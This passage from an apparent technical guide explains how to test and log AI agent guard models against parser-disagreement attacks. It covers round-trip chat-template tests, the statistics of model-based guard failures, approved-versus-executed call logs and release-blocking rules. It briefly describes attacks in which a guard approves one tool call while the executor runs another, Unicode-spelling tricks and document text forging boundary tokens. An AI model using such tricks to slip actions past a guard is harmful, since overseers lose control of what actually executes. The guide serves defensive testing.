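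A round-trip test has to start with a value, because a test that starts with JSON text and expects the same text back will fail over harmless differences in spacing. To test a chat template the same way, test code can split the finished token sequence at its boundary tokens and check that it recovers the original messages and roles, whatever the messages contain.

The third property can expose problems that a differential test misses. For example, a test comparing CouchDB's two parsers would have passed after the fix, even though the database still accepted repeated names.

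For the last property, the tests should include responses with several calls, missing or repeated IDs, and results that arrive out of order. With a single call, matching by position and matching by ID always produce the same pairing.

### When one component is a model

A model's output can vary between runs on the same input, whereas a conventional parser needs only one run because its result is always the same. If a guard model approves café.txt in one Unicode form and refuses it in another, the form may not have caused the difference.

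The team therefore has to run each version many times with its production settings. It should also test a placebo, an edit that shouldn't matter, such as the extra space Demirkiran and Ernstberger added after an action. If the placebo changes decisions as often as the new spelling does, the spelling is not the cause.

Small samples can make chance look like an effect. Suppose the model wrongly approves a deletion in 2 of 25 trials (8%) with one spelling and 7 of 25 (28%) with the other. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, a gap at least this large would arise about 14% of the time if the spelling made no difference. These trials therefore don't establish that the two rates differ.

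A result of zero failures also needs an interval. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, contains every failure rate p that is reasonably consistent with the result. At 95% confidence it allows the observed rate to differ from p by up to 1.96 standard errors. The standard error for n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), so when the observed rate is zero, the highest rate in the interval satisfies:

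p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives:

p = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

If a guard has no failures in 25 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 3.84 / 28.84, or 13.3%. A guard that fails 5% of the time would pass all 25 trials in 28% of attempts, because 0.95²⁵ is about 0.28.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 13.3% |
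| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

The interval covers only the conditions of the test. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out about their own 25-trial results that repeated trials of one prompt don't measure what happens with other documents or tasks. Such trials also can't rule out failures against an attacker who adapts to the guard, or after the provider updates the model. Running 381 different documents once each is usually more informative than running one document 381 times. If the team picks the 381 at random from its real documents, the interval applies to that collection.

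### What to log

Testing can't cover every input, so the running system should keep enough evidence to reconstruct a disagreement. A log written only by the guard isn't enough, because in the tool-call attacks it recorded the approved call while the executor ran another. For a request to rename café.txt, a useful log would include the following:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original bytes | `{"old":"cafe\u0301.txt","new":"menu.txt"}` | Repeating the parse later |
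| Normalized text | `caf\u00E9.txt` | Checking what the guard compared with its list |
| Approved object | old: `cafe\u0301.txt`; new: `menu.txt`; replace: false | Establishing what the approval covered |
| Executed object | old: `cafe\u0301.txt`; new: `menu.txt`; replace: false | Finding any later change |
| Versions | Guard 2.4, JSON parser 1.9, file tool 3.1, Unicode 18.0 | Finding other calls with the same fault |

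Each log entry also needs the call's ID and the tool server's identity. Its version field should cover the model, the tokenizer, the approved schema and any settings that affect parsing.

The executor has to write its own log entry after its last parse, recording the object it executed. If it copies the guard's entry, the two entries will always match, even when the executor ran something different. For a shell command, the executor's entry should list the arguments that the program received.

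If the provider returns only a parsed call, the log should mark the first entry as the provider's version.

The program that displays the log also parses text. A line break in a file name could look like the start of a new entry, and the two spellings of café.txt would look the same, so the log should store unusual characters as escapes, as in the table.

Such a log poses a considerable privacy risk. It can contain passwords, medical details and passages from private documents, and storing several versions of a call creates more copies of them. The contents of a file may also remain in the log after someone has deleted the file.

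A team can reduce this drawback by keeping the full entries for a short time, perhaps 30 days, and giving only a few people access. After that, it can keep only the versions, the decision and a hash of each object, which is a short code computed from its contents. If the hashes of the approved and executed objects match, the objects were the same. A mismatch doesn't reveal what changed, so the team should keep the full entries in that case until someone has investigated. The hash should also use a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the log could identify a phone number by hashing every possible number.

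The system should compute the hashes before it removes private values from the log entry. Removing the values first can destroy the evidence, because if a filter replaces both file names with the word "removed", nobody can tell whether they differed.

### Results that should block a release

A team should decide before testing which results will stop a release, because it is tempting to excuse a failure once the work is finished. These are reasonable defaults:

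| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The guard and executor accept the same bytes but read a checked value differently | Block |
| The approved and executed objects differ | Block |
| The guard accepts an ambiguous call | Block |
| Text from a document produces a boundary token | Block |
| Normalizing a name twice gives a new result | Block |
| An ordinary call fails or causes a disagreement | Block until someone finds the cause |
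| The guard rejects a call that the executor would accept | Review, unless many users would meet it |
| The guard approves a call that the executor rejects | Review, and check that the failure has no side effects |
| Two components disagree about a value that no decision uses | Record it, and check again when the rules change |

One failure is enough for the results marked "Block", however many other inputs passed, because these components follow specifications and an attacker can repeat an input that works.

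A model's decisions need a different rule, since some failures are likely. The team can set a maximum failure rate for each tool and block the release if the top of the confidence interval exceeds it. If the limit is 1%, 25 trials without a failure are too few, and 381 are enough only if none fails. For a tool that deletes files or sends money, the tolerable rate may be too low to demonstrate by testing. The team should then release the tool only if ordinary code limits what a wrong decision can do.
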